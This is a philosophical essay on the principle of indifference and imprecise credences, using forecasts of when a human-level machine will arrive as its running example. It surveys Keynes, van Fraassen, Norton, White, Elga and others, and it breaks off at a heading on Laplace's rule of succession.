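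Laplace wrote that if the cases are not equally possible, we must first work out how possible each one is, which he called "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". For example, someone who tosses a coin at most twice, stopping if heads comes up, might list three cases: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice. Treating these as equally likely would give a probability of 2/3 for getting heads, which is wrong because heads on the first toss is as likely as the other two cases together.

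*The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the rule's wording, traces the idea back before Laplace, to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. Bernoulli's example was a jar containing known numbers of black and white balls, where we see no reason why one ball should be drawn more readily than another. Johannes von Kries named the rule the principle of insufficient reason in 1886. The economist John Maynard Keynes found that name clumsy and renamed it the principle of indifference.

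Keynes (1921) states the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability*. If we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, then they are equally probable relative to what we know. Modern versions make the list of alternatives explicit. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) starts from a partition, which divides the possible outcomes into cases of which exactly one must occur. If there are *n* cases and no relevant evidence about which one is true, a rational person gives each a credence of 1/*n*. A claim and its denial form a partition with two cases, so each gets a credence of one half.

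### Keynes's countries and the choice of cases

Keynes named the rule to criticise it. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, the rule assigns "this book is red" a probability of one half, because the statement is either true or false. "This book is black" and "this book is blue" also get one half each. At most one of the three statements can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but the rule makes them add up to 1.5.

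Keynes's next example also counts against the reply that we should have listed all the colours and divided the credence equally among them. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing about the size or population of these countries. If we count three cases, France gets one third. If we group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, there are two cases and France gets one half. Keynes did not think the number of names we happen to have for parts of a region could be evidence of how many people live there.

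Arrival dates raise the same difficulty. Suppose a reader in 2000 wants a credence for the claim that somebody will build a human-level machine by 2050, and gives each possible case equal probability. The credence depends on how the reader divides the cases, even if the reader learns nothing new about machines. It is one half if the cases are "by 2050" and "not by 2050", but one quarter if they are "by 2050", "from 2051 to 2100", "later" and "never". It is two thirds if the reader splits arrival by 2050 into machines copied from the brain and machines of some other design, and keeps "not by 2050" as the third case.

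Some philosophers, including Keynes, have replied that the rule applies only to one privileged partition. The obvious candidate is the finest one, but time has no finest division, and choosing a very fine one produces strange results. Suppose the reader treats each day of the next thousand years as a separate case and adds one more, "not within a thousand years". If all the cases are equally probable, that last one has only a tiny probability. The reader would then be almost certain that the machine will arrive within a thousand years, only because they divided that period into days and left the alternative as a single case.

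*Against Self-Location* (2024) disputes the suggestion, sometimes made by philosophers, that the paradoxes arise only when there are infinitely many outcomes. It argues that the outcomes on a finite list may also be the wrong ones to treat equally. The reader with four periods therefore still needs a reason for choosing those four.

### One half for two deadlines

A forecaster might avoid the choice of partition by always using two cases, "by the deadline" and "not by the deadline". This fails as soon as there are two deadlines. Let the credence in arrival within 25 years be one half, and the credence in arrival within 50 years also be one half. A machine that arrives within 50 years arrives either in the first 25 or in the second 25, so

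P(within 50) = P(within 25) + P(between 25 and 50).

The left side and the first term on the right are both one half, so the last term must be zero. The forecaster must therefore be certain that if the machine does not arrive in the first 25 years, it will not arrive in the next 25 either, but ignorance gives the forecaster no reason for that certainty.

Assigning a probability of one half out of ignorance is harder to justify when there are several deadlines. If arrival within one year and arrival within 50 years both get one half, the probability of arrival in the 49 years between is zero. One half can be right for a single deadline, but it can be right for several only if the forecaster has grounds for ruling out every date between them.

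### Wine, cubes and years

Someone who settles on a range of possible values still has to choose how to measure them. Van Fraassen's version of a puzzle by Richard von Mises concerns a glass with 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, of which at least 1 is wine and at least 1 is water. The problem is to find the probability that at least half the liquid is water.

The proportion of water in a mixture of wine and water lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If every value in that range is equally likely, the probability that at least half the liquid is water is 50%. But we can also describe the mixture by the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9. At least half the liquid is water when this ratio is 1 or less, and the values from 1/9 to 1 cover only a tenth of the range. If every value of this ratio is equally likely, the probability is therefore 10%. The ratio of water to wine also lies between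 1/9 and 9, but at least half the liquid is water when that ratio is 1 or more, so treating its values as equally likely gives a probability of 90%.

Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If we spread our credence evenly over edge length, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. The same cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimetres, and spreading our credence evenly over face area makes that probability 1/4. They have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, and spreading it evenly over volume makes it 1/8.

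The time until an invention arrives can also be measured in several ways. Suppose the reader in 2000 knows only that the machine will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from then. If the reader spreads credence evenly over those years, arrival within fifty years gets a credence of 49/999, or about 5%.

But the reader may be more unsure about the order of magnitude than about the year, and so assign a probability of one third each to arrival in 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years. This spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time. The base-10 logarithm of 50 is about 1.7 and that of 1,000 is 3, so the probability of arrival within 50 years is now 1.7/3, or about 57%.

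The reader could also spread credence evenly over the speed of the work. If the work takes *t* years, researchers complete on average 1/*t* of it each year, a share between 0.001 and 1. They finish within fifty years if this share is at least 0.02, so the credence that they do is 0.98/0.999, or about 98%.

| Credence spread evenly over | Arrival within fifty years |
|---|---|
| The number of years | 5% |
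| The logarithm of the number of years | 57% |
| The average share of the work done each year | 98% |

Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of a quantity has some merit. Van Fraassen explains that for a quantity that is always positive, such as a length or a mass, this is the only distribution that stays the same whatever the unit. It also gives consistent answers for the cubes, provided the range excludes zero. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of an edge under 2 cm is 63% whether we start from length or from area. For the machine, we would likewise get 57% whether we started from time or from speed.

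The method's success is limited, because its answers stay the same when the quantity is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but not when a constant is added. Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing this for the wine and water, where the logarithm gives 27% if we start from the proportion of water and 50% if we start from the ratio of wine to water. With dates, changing the starting year adds a constant to every time. Suppose we count from the first computers, about fifty years before 2000, instead of from 2000. The possible times then run from 51 to 1,050 years, and arrival by 2050 means arrival within 100 years. The logarithm now gives arrival by 2050 a probability of log(100/51)/log(1,050/51), or about 22%, compared with 57% when we counted from 2000.

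The probability also depends on the endpoints. If we count from 2000 again but allow up to 10,000 years, the 57% falls to 42%, and if we allow a million years, it falls to 28%. All these figures also assume that the machine will eventually arrive, which is part of the question.

Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, propose another repair that uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) states the rule precisely within inductive logic, arguing that this is necessary because the standard mathematics of probability cannot separate valid uses of the rule from invalid ones. Even if the wine/water paradox were solved, a forecaster would still have to decide whether years, orders of magnitude or speeds are the right way to describe research.

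Many writers respond that the puzzles are badly posed and that we need to know which quantity is evenly spread. Van Fraassen points out that this response abandons the principle, which was meant to supply a probability where information was missing. If somebody has to tell us which quantity to use, the probability comes from that information.

### Ten inventions and one unfinished program

The second part of the old principle, which van Fraassen separates from the first, is that we should treat events as independent unless we have reason not to. Events are independent if one happening makes another neither more nor less likely. Together, the two parts turn ignorance about many inventions into confidence that at least one will arrive. If we give each of ten speculative technologies a probability of one half and treat them as independent, the probability that all ten fail is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in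 1,024. The probability that at least one arrives is therefore 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%.

Yet we can neither prove nor refute "at least one of the ten will arrive" either. If we gave that claim a probability of one half, and the ten were equally likely and independent, each would have a probability of only about 6.7%. Independence also prevents the forecaster from learning from failures, so a forecaster who started with one half for each of the ten would still give the tenth a probability of one half after the other nine had failed.

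Keynes had found a similar problem in a bag of black and white balls in unknown proportion. The principle of indifference permits treating every possible *number* of black balls as equally likely, or treating each *ball* as independently having an equal chance of being black or white. Applied to the ten technologies, the first method gives equal credence to each number of successes from 0 to 10. The probability that all ten fail is then 1/11, and the probability of at least one success is about 91%, although each technology still has a credence of one half. A forecaster who thinks the ten share some obstacle, such as a lack of computing power, would find this more sensible than assuming independence. But believing in a shared obstacle requires evidence about the technologies, which the principle of indifference doesn't provide.

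The same freedom affects Bostrom's argument, where a credence of one half in the software gave 0.47 for a human-level machine by 2050. If the software instead needs four independent advances, say in vision, language, planning and movement, and each gets one half, the probability of the machine falls to 0.06. If we treat Bostrom's two ways of copying the brain as independent routes, either of which would be enough, and give each one half, it rises to 0.71. So long as the numbers come from indifference, the machine looks less likely with each requirement we list and more likely with each alternative method.

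### Evidential symmetry

These paradoxes depend on the step from knowing little to treating outcomes as equally likely. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, distinguishes two principles. The weaker requires equal credence in two claims if they are *evidentially symmetric*, meaning that the evidence supports neither more than the other. The stronger adds that when we have no evidence, all the possibilities we recognise are evidentially symmetric. Richard Pettigrew defends the stronger principle, while Keynes and Roger White accept only the weaker.

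*A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (Novack 2010) sets out White's defence, which uses the example of a factory that makes thin square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side under 1 inch than a side over 1 inch, and no more reason to expect an area under 1 square inch than an area between 1 and 2. But a plate has a side under 1 inch exactly when it has an area under 1 square inch. So if symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, we have no more reason to expect a side over 1 inch than an area between 1 and 2 square inches.

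That cannot be right, because every plate with an area between 1 and 2 square inches has a side over 1 inch, and so does every plate with an area between 2 and 4. There must be more reason to expect a side over 1 inch than an area between 1 and 2 square inches. White derives this contradiction without using credences, so the principle of indifference cannot be to blame for it. He concludes that at least one of the judgements of symmetry was false. This does not refute the principle, which applies only where the symmetry is real.

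White's reasoning also applies to deadlines. Suppose the evidence is balanced between arrival and non-arrival within 25 years, and also within 50 years, and that the technology could arrive between the two deadlines. There is more reason to expect arrival within 50 years than within 25, because the longer period includes the shorter. For the same reason, there is more reason to expect no arrival within 25 years than no arrival within 50. Since arrival and non-arrival within 50 years have equal support, arrival within 25 years must have less support than non-arrival within 25 years, which contradicts the supposition. The evidence can therefore be balanced for at most one deadline, and a person who gives arrival by 2050 a probability of one half is claiming that 2050 is that deadline. This is a definite claim about the pace of research, and someone who knew nothing about research would have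 no grounds for it.

Novack also believes the principle but thinks White accepts too much in order to defend it. We are supposed to know nothing relevant about the factory, yet White's view implies that our reasons favour one side of at least one question. Novack asks where these reasons could come from, since reasons we are unaware of cannot guide what we believe. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails.

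Novack would rather deny that symmetry always carries over along a chain of claims. A witness to a robbery who looks at a long row of colour samples may be unable to tell any sample from its neighbour, and so have no more reason to pick one than the other as the colour of the getaway car. But the witness can still tell the first sample from the thousandth, and so may have more reason to pick one of those two. Novack also reads the conclusion of the principle more loosely, as requiring only that we not lean towards one claim over another, which we can achieve by suspending judgement. Someone may suspend judgement on whether Bertrand Russell wore a blue sweater on his fortieth birthday, and also on whether he wore one on his fortieth or forty-first, although the second claim would be true in more circumstances.

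A person could suspend judgement both on whether the machine will exist within 25 years and on whether it will exist within 50. This is consistent only because suspending judgement does not mean having a credence of one half. Novack gives up the requirement that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, so this defence does not support a forecaster who wants to assign a probability.

### Equal confidence or no comparison

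Eva also replaces numbers with judgements such as "I am more confident of this than of that". The natural translation of the principle into these terms is that an ignorant person should be equally confident of every case in a partition. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) welcomes the result that such a person has the same degree of belief in every claim that is neither certain nor impossible.

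Eva rejects it because it leads to bad bets. In the cube factory with measurements in feet, it makes a person equally confident that a face has an area between 1 and 2 square feet and that it has an area between 1 and 4. Suppose this person holds a ticket that pays a million dollars if the area is between 1 and 2. They would not pay a cent to exchange it for one that pays a million if the area is between 1 and 4, even though the second ticket would also win if the area were between 2 and 4.

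On Eva's preferred version, an ignorant person does not compare the cases, even to judge them equally likely, but can still make comparisons that follow from logic. Someone who knows nothing about machine intelligence would not rank its arrival by 2050 against its non-arrival by then, but would be more confident that it will arrive by 2060 than by 2050.

Evidence then makes further comparisons possible. Eva returns to Keynes's countries and imagines a stranger, Sue, who is French, British or Irish. We have no idea which, but we know that rugby is more popular in Ireland than in the other two. On learning that Sue likes rugby, we can rank Ireland above France and Britain. Eva's version seems to me*—*

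on the strength of that example*—*more faithful to ignorance than White's or Novack's, but it gives a forecaster no number, and certainly not one half.

### Are bloxors greeblic?

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a probability of one half for a narrower kind of case. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a post against treating uncertainty about AI as a reason for calm, he considers the question "are bloxors greeblic?" The words are invented, so a reader has no evidence either way. Alexander holds that we should give 50% to a statement we are totally uncertain about, and that anyone who gives a different figure has to make a specific case for it.

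A bet illustrates the appeal of equal probabilities. Suppose you must name a price for a ticket that pays £1 if bloxors are greeblic, and an opponent who may know the answer then decides whether you buy or sell at that price. At 20p or 80p you could lose 80p, but at 50p you can lose at most 50p. This makes 50p the cautious price, but choosing it to guard against an opponent doesn't mean you believe bloxors are as likely to be greeblic as not.

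The economist William Stanley Jevons had made a similar claim in the nineteenth century, giving a probability of one half to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half for people who know no Arabic. He also suspected that Jevons had been influenced by the word "positive", which we do understand, and asked whether he would have given one half to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". Few numbers are perfect cubes, so anyone who understands that phrase has reason to give the second statement a lower probability.

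Even if we don't know what two statements say, knowing how they are related can rule out giving each a probability of one half. Novack imagines somebody who is thinking of two claims and reveals only that they cannot both be true and might both be false. The listener knows nothing about the subject of either claim, but giving each a probability of one half would leave no probability for both being false. Alexander's rule is therefore safest for a single statement considered alone.

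Alexander does not assign equal probabilities in every case of uncertainty. In the same post he imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and someone who lists a hundred things it might do, one of which is to kill everyone, and so puts the danger at 1%. He objects that the scenarios are not equally specific or likely. He also says that if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects it doesn't, because most things don't. Unlike a bloxor, a drug is a kind of thing we know about, and we know how such things usually turn out.

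### Balanced evidence and absent evidence

A credence of one half can reflect either balanced evidence or almost no evidence. A player may reasonably give one half to red on the first draw from a bag known to hold 50 red balls and 50 white ones, and also from a bag whose balls are known only to be red or white. As Keynes notes, both ways of dividing up the possible contents of the second bag lead to that answer.

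The two players should respond differently to the first draw. If the first ball is red and is not put back, the player who knows the contents slightly lowers their credence that the second ball is red, to 49/99. The player with the unknown bag, who treated every number of red balls as equally likely, raises theirs to 2/3. If this player had instead treated each ball as independently equally likely to be either colour, their credence would stay at one half. The first player's balanced evidence determines how to respond to the draw, but the second player's response depends on an assumption that the evidence did not supply.

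The principle works best where there is a known physical symmetry. The Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor of parallel lines will cross one. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every position and angle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%, and experiments agree closely. Van Fraassen shows that treating every height of the needle's end as equally likely, instead of every angle, would give 25%. The angle is the better choice because turning the floor should make no difference to the answer, but this symmetry is a physical fact about needles and floors that could have been otherwise.

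Keynes thought that every use of the principle of indifference relies on a judgement that every known difference between the outcomes is irrelevant to their probability. We treat black and white balls alike because we judge their colour irrelevant to which one is drawn. We could not treat them alike if we were drawing them with a magnet and knew that the black ones were iron and the white ones tin.

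That judgement is hard to make about a described technology with a deadline. The claim "Engineers will build a human-level machine by 2050" covers one period of fifty years, while its denial covers all later dates and the possibility that it never happens. The machine also needs several parts to work together, and it will fail if any one of them is missing. These differences count against arrival by 2050, while fast progress or a working prototype would count in favour. Even if a stranger announces that somebody will build a "florb" by 2050, we learn that a florb is something to be built and that there is a deadline, which is more than we know about bloxors.

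Existing research weakens the comparison further. By 2000 people had worked on artificial intelligence for about half a century, and Bostrom could cite both failed forecasts and progress in hardware and neuroscience. Someone who weighed this record might have reached a credence of one half in adequate software by 2050, and could have said which new results would raise or lower it. Choosing one half because nobody knew the answer would have given no reason to prefer it to the one sixteenth that comes from dividing the software into four parts.

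## Representing ignorance without a single number

The paradoxes in the previous section depend on the assumption that an ignorant person's degrees of belief add up as probabilities do. Most writers keep this assumption and blame the principle of indifference for the paradoxes. Norton rejects the assumption instead. He considers the principle almost a platitude and concludes that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance.

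### One value for every claim

Suppose we have no reason to favour any of three cases: somebody builds a human-level machine by 2050, somebody builds one later, or nobody ever does. Under the principle of indifference, we should give all three the same degree of belief, which Norton writes as *I*. We can merge the last two cases into "not by 2050". If our ignorance is complete, we also have no reason to favour either of the two remaining cases, so we should believe them equally. "By 2050" already has the value *I*, so "not by 2050" must have the same value, even though each of the two cases it combines also has the value *I*.

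*I* cannot be a probability. The probability of "not by 2050" is the sum of the probabilities of "later" and "never", so *I* would have to equal *I* + *I*. That is true only if *I* is 0, but then "by 2050", "later" and "never" would have a total probability of 0, although one of them must be true. Norton concludes that *I* lies between certainty and complete disbelief but is not a quantity we can add. A completely ignorant person has this degree of belief in every contingent claim (one that logic alone does not settle).

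A critic could object that the lists of two and three cases differ, so indifference might be right for one and wrong for the other. Norton therefore adds an argument that does not depend on merging cases. In it, we are waiting for a coded message about land and sea, which could be written with either of two code books. Any number that stands for a claim in Book A stands for its denial in Book B, so 6 means "sea" in one and "not sea" in the other. We expect the sender to use Book A, then learn that it will be Book B. If we know nothing about the sea, the switch should not change how strongly we believe message 6, so "sea" and "not sea" must warrant equal belief.

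The same reasoning applies to "land and sea", "land but no sea", "sea but no land" and "neither". If a probability represented our ignorance about each statement, it would have to equal the probability of the statement's denial, so it would be one half. The four probabilities would then add up to 2, but they must add up to 1 because exactly one of the statements is true.

Norton admits that the state of belief in his theory resists the usual method of learning from evidence. A person in it would also be no more confident of a machine by 2060 than of one by 2050, which is the kind of result that Eva rejected because it leads to bad bets. Norton describes the limiting case of complete ignorance. Few people who argue about technology are that ignorant, so most forecasters need a way to represent something less extreme.

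### Not supporting a claim and counting against it

In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) regrets having used the word "ignorance" and speaks instead of neutral support, because he wants to describe what the evidence warrants rather than anyone's opinion. His example compares two theories about Planck's constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics. On the first, the constant may differ between universes and we have no indication of what values it takes. On the second, a random process creates universes and spreads the constant over a wide range with known probabilities. The second theory gives us good reason to doubt that the constant lies in any particular small interval, while the first gives us no reason to believe or doubt this.

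A single probability cannot distinguish ignorance about a claim from evidence against it. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, so any probability we withhold from the claim goes to its denial. Suppose a forecaster knows that an invention will arrive within the next two hundred years but has no idea when, and gives each of the twenty decades 5%. The forecaster is then 95% confident that it will not arrive in the 2040s. An engineer who had studied the problem and found strong reasons against the 2040s might reach the same 95%.

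Benétreau-Dupin (2014) gives a more everyday example in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*. Someone who has no idea how long *The Tempest* is might consider 20,000 different word counts equally plausible, and so give a probability of 1/20,000 to its having exactly 16,633 words. The same person might give the same probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. They would be astonished to learn that the screenplay claim was true, but not that the play had 16,633 words, because they had no reason to think that count less likely than any other.

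Arbitrary probabilities can also lead to confident conclusions. Norton imagines somebody who must spread probability over infinitely many values of an unknown quantity and arbitrarily assigns 0.00095 to the 135th value and 0.00005 to the 136th. Evidence then excludes all the other values. The two remaining probabilities must now add up to 1 while keeping their ratio of 19 to 1, so this person becomes 95% confident of the 135th value, even though none of the evidence favoured it over the 136th.

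### Weatherson's default

*Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) uses a distinction from the economist Frank Knight to explain what is missing in such cases. A claim is *risky* if we do not know whether it is true but have good reason to give it a particular probability. A roulette player can justify 1/37 for each slot of a fair wheel, even after the ball has landed, if she did not see where. A claim is *uncertain* if we cannot justify giving it anything close to a precise probability. The difference is one of degree. Keynes, whom Weatherson quotes, put the weather near the risky end and counted the price of copper twenty years ahead, or "the obsolescence of a new invention", as uncertain.

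Weatherson's main claim is that uncertainty is the default, and that being able to treat a claim as risky is a "cognitive achievement". The roulette player has achieved this by knowing how the wheel works. A rule that tells anybody without evidence to assign a probability of one half makes the achievement trivial. Weatherson invokes the programmer's saying "garbage in, garbage out", because the rule is supposed to turn ignorance into a guide to life.

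Applied to Bostrom's fifty years, this puts the same burden on a sceptic who says 1% as on someone who says 50%.

Weatherson accepts symmetry. If our evidence is the same for two claims, we should treat them alike, but we can do this by giving both a probability range from 0.2 to 0.8. Equal treatment requires giving each a probability of one half only if we assume that each must have a single number.

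### Credences as a committee

A range of this kind is an *imprecise credence*, a state of belief that philosophers represent by a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise credences that obey the laws of probability and revises them in the standard way when evidence comes in. The committee represents a person who believes only what its members agree on.

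Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows why somebody might want to use a committee of probability functions instead of just one. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences if people simply want the highest expected winnings. The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires blue to be more probable than red, because yellow wins in both bets. A committee can represent the difference these people care about, because all its members give red a probability of 1/3, while their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3.

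Benétreau-Dupin uses committees to answer Norton. On his account, a committee is neutral about a claim if for every member who gives it some credence *c*, another gives it 1 − *c*. A committee whose credences run evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore neutral, but one whose credences run from 0.1 to 0.8 is not, because no member at 0.9 balances the member at 0.1.

He also gives an example with three committee members and three claims, which we can take to be "by 2050", "later" and "never". Each member assigns a probability of 0.9 to a different claim and 0.05 to each of the others. The probability of "by 2050" then ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, and the probability of its denial ranges from 0.1 to 0.95. The members disagree about whether "by 2050" or its denial is more likely. Someone who assigned one third to each claim would make the denial twice as likely as "by 2050".

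This does not fully reproduce Norton's state. Every member still adds probabilities, so the range for a claim made of two parts normally lies higher than the range for either part. Benétreau-Dupin can remove the difference only by adopting a very demanding rule, under which we prefer one claim to another only when its lowest credence exceeds the other's highest. He also gives up the idea that one representation must serve for every case of ignorance. Norton regards the device as an indirect way of using additive quantities to imitate a non-additive state. He may be right, but a committee's credences can change with new evidence, and it is hard to see how a person in state *I* could move to any other state.

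### A range that never narrows

The widest possible committee, whose members' credences in a machine by 2050 cover everything from 0 to 1, cannot learn either. Suppose a research result appears that is ten times more likely if the machine is coming by then than if it is not. Each member multiplies their odds by ten. The member who started at about 9% moves to about 50%, and the member who started at about 0.1% moves to about 1%, but somebody who started even lower takes the place at 0.1%. The members at 0 and 1 do not move. The committee's range is still 0 to 1 and will stay there whatever evidence arrives, which philosophers call *belief inertia*.

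The problem did not trouble the statistician Peter Walley, who thought complete ignorance was a trivial state of mind that nobody should expect to be useful in practice. The usual remedy is to start from near-ignorance, with a range that stops short of 0 and 1. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 60%, and the evidence is a hundred times more likely if the machine is coming than if it is not. The range then widens to 9% to 99%. After a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence, it narrows to 91% to more than 99.99%, so the probabilities in it are nearly the same.

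The remedy works, but someone has to choose where the range stops. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma. Many people adopt imprecise credences because they want their beliefs to reflect only their evidence. If they keep the full range, new evidence cannot narrow it, and if they cut off the ends without evidence, they seem to break their own rule. Another proposal is to discard the probability functions that made the observed evidence extremely unlikely, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has worked out precisely how.

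The dilemma is less serious than it sounds for technology forecasts, because forecasters usually have some evidence about where a range should end. But a range such as "0.1% to 60%" is also a claim about the evidence, and a forecaster should be ready to defend both figures.

### White's painted coin

Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference, raised a different objection. Suppose you know nothing about a claim X. A friend who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The friend then paints over the coin's own markings, so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with "X" facing up.

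Before the toss, your credence in heads was one half. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. If your credence in X covers the whole range from 0 to 1, your credence in heads must now cover it too. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up. White finds it absurd that seeing an uninformative word should make you lose your confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of having landed heads. The change also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that if you know what your credence will be after you learn something, you should have that credence already.

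Defenders answer that the word is informative to each member of the committee. A member who gives X a credence of 0.9 takes "X" facing up as good evidence of heads, and raises their credence in heads to 0.9. If "not X" had come up, the same member would have lowered it to 0.1. Each outcome had an even chance, so the average is still one half, and every member obeys the Reflection Principle. The committee's final range is the same either way, but different members hold the credences within it. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, does not accept that this saves the standard account. He argues that its defenders must either give a compelling reason to reject the Reflection Principle or admit that the credence in heads should stay precise. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, offers a single solution to this problem and to belief inertia.

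A case Weatherson had described some years earlier makes the spreading look more natural. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses, so she gives "the die landed 2" a probability of 1/6. Then she hears Mack celebrating and concludes that his horse won. She now knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, but she has no idea how good horse 2 is. It would be odd for her to insist on 1/6 when an expert on the horses would now give a quite different figure. White's coin has the same structure, so his puzzle is a weaker objection than it first appears. It still leaves defenders with the uncomfortable consequence that free information can make a person's credences less definite.

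### Turning down five dollars

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences because he thinks nobody can explain how a rational person who has them should act. He grants that they look attractive in some cases. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no exact probability that toothpaste will come next seems right.

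Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Somebody offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance. With Bet A you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With Bet B you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a precise credence takes at least one bet. Your range includes values above and below both 40% and 60%, so it seems you may refuse Bet A and, a moment later, Bet B. If you do, you end up with nothing, when taking both bets would have given you $5 for certain.

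One response is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify a precise credence, it is also too vague to justify valuing a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. He also thinks it doesn't help to plan on taking Bet B after refusing Bet A. In his example, Sally cares only about money, and Bet B offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she has already refused Bet A, so he sees no reason why her refusal should matter.

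In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If you apply this rule to each bet separately, you refuse both, because Bet A could have an expected value as low as −$5 and Bet B as low as −$7.50. But you know that both bets are coming. If you take Bet A, you will then want Bet B, since adding it replaces a possible loss with a certain $5. If you refuse Bet A, you will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. So you take Bet A, and then Bet B. Elga has since acknowledged in an erratum that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both.

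Bradley and Steele, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), think Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices without such a strict rule. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) treats cases like Elga's as evidence for imprecise credences, once we account for how complicated our intuitions about rational choice are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who cannot compare two goods also get into trouble over sequences of choices, yet few would conclude that all goods must be comparable. Elga's bets show that a person with a wide range should consider related decisions together, but not that the person had evidence for a single number.

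### A precaution with odds from 0.1% to 60%

The choice of rule matters when somebody has to decide whether to pay for a precaution. Suppose a government expects a new technology to cause £100 million of damage if it arrives before anyone has prepared, and a precaution would prevent all of it. The government's credence that the technology will arrive in the relevant period runs from 0.1% to 60%. Multiplying the damage by these probabilities gives an expected cost of doing nothing that runs from £0.1 million to £60 million.

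If the precaution costs £10 million, members of the government's committee with a credence above 10% would pay for it and the others would not. On the cautious principle that we should prefer an option only when all the members do, the government has no preference, so it needs a further rule to reach a decision.

Under the *worst-case rule*, the government judges each option by its highest expected cost. That is £60 million for doing nothing and £10 million for the precaution, so the government pays for the precaution. The *best-case rule* uses the lowest expected cost instead, which is only £0.1 million for doing nothing, so the government does not pay. The government can also take a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected costs. With equal weights, doing nothing costs about £30 million and the government pays. It would pay as long as the worst case had a weight of at least 17%.

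A government that gave the technology a probability of one half would put the expected damage at £50 million. Comparing this with the three rules shows what changes when the government no longer uses a single probability.

| How the government decides | Most it would pay | Price £10m | Price £40m | Price £55m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence of one half | £50m | Pays | Pays | Does not pay |
| Worst-case rule | £60m | Pays | Pays | Pays |
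| Equal weight on both ends | About £30m | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Best-case rule | £0.1m | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |

Refusing to treat arrival and non-arrival as equally probable therefore favours neither dismissing the technology nor preparing for it. If the precaution costs £55 million, a government that replaces a probability of one half with the worst-case rule starts to pay for it. If it costs £40 million, a government that replaces one half with equal weights stops paying. Even if Nordmann is right that nobody had grounds for equal probability, it would not follow that anyone could ignore the prospect. If Bostrom accepted the criticism, he would still have to defend a range of probabilities and a decision rule before he had an argument for preparing.

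The decision rule can also bring back a probability of one half. The range from 0.1% to 60% is not neutral by Benétreau-Dupin's test, because it includes 0.1% but not 99.9% to balance it. If the government knew less and its range ran from 0.1% to 99.9%, equal weights would lead it to pay up to £50 million. That is the same limit as if it had considered the technology as likely as not, even though it had refused to adopt that belief.

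The worst-case rule has its own awkward consequence when the technology is welcome. Suppose an investor can spend £10 million now on a factory that will return £100 million if the technology arrives. In the investor's worst case, the probability of arrival is 0.1% and the expected return is £0.1 million, so the investor keeps the money. The government and the investor have the same evidence and follow the same rule, yet the government acts as if the technology were fairly likely and the investor acts as if it were almost out of the question. The rule expresses caution about losses and gives no information about whether the technology will come.

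If the range of credences runs from 0 to 1, the worst-case rule would have the government pay almost £100 million to prevent £100 million of damage from any invention that nobody had ruled out. Under the best-case rule it would pay nothing. Neither decision depends on the evidence, which begins to matter when it moves the ends of the range. If the highest credence fell from 60% to 8%, the government would refuse to pay £10 million under all three rules. If the lowest rose from 0.1% to 12%, it would pay under all three.

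## Estimating an arrival date from a record of failure

The government in the last example needed evidence to narrow its range. The simplest evidence about a machine that does not exist is how long people have tried and failed to build it. Laplace's rule of succession turns that length of time into a probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

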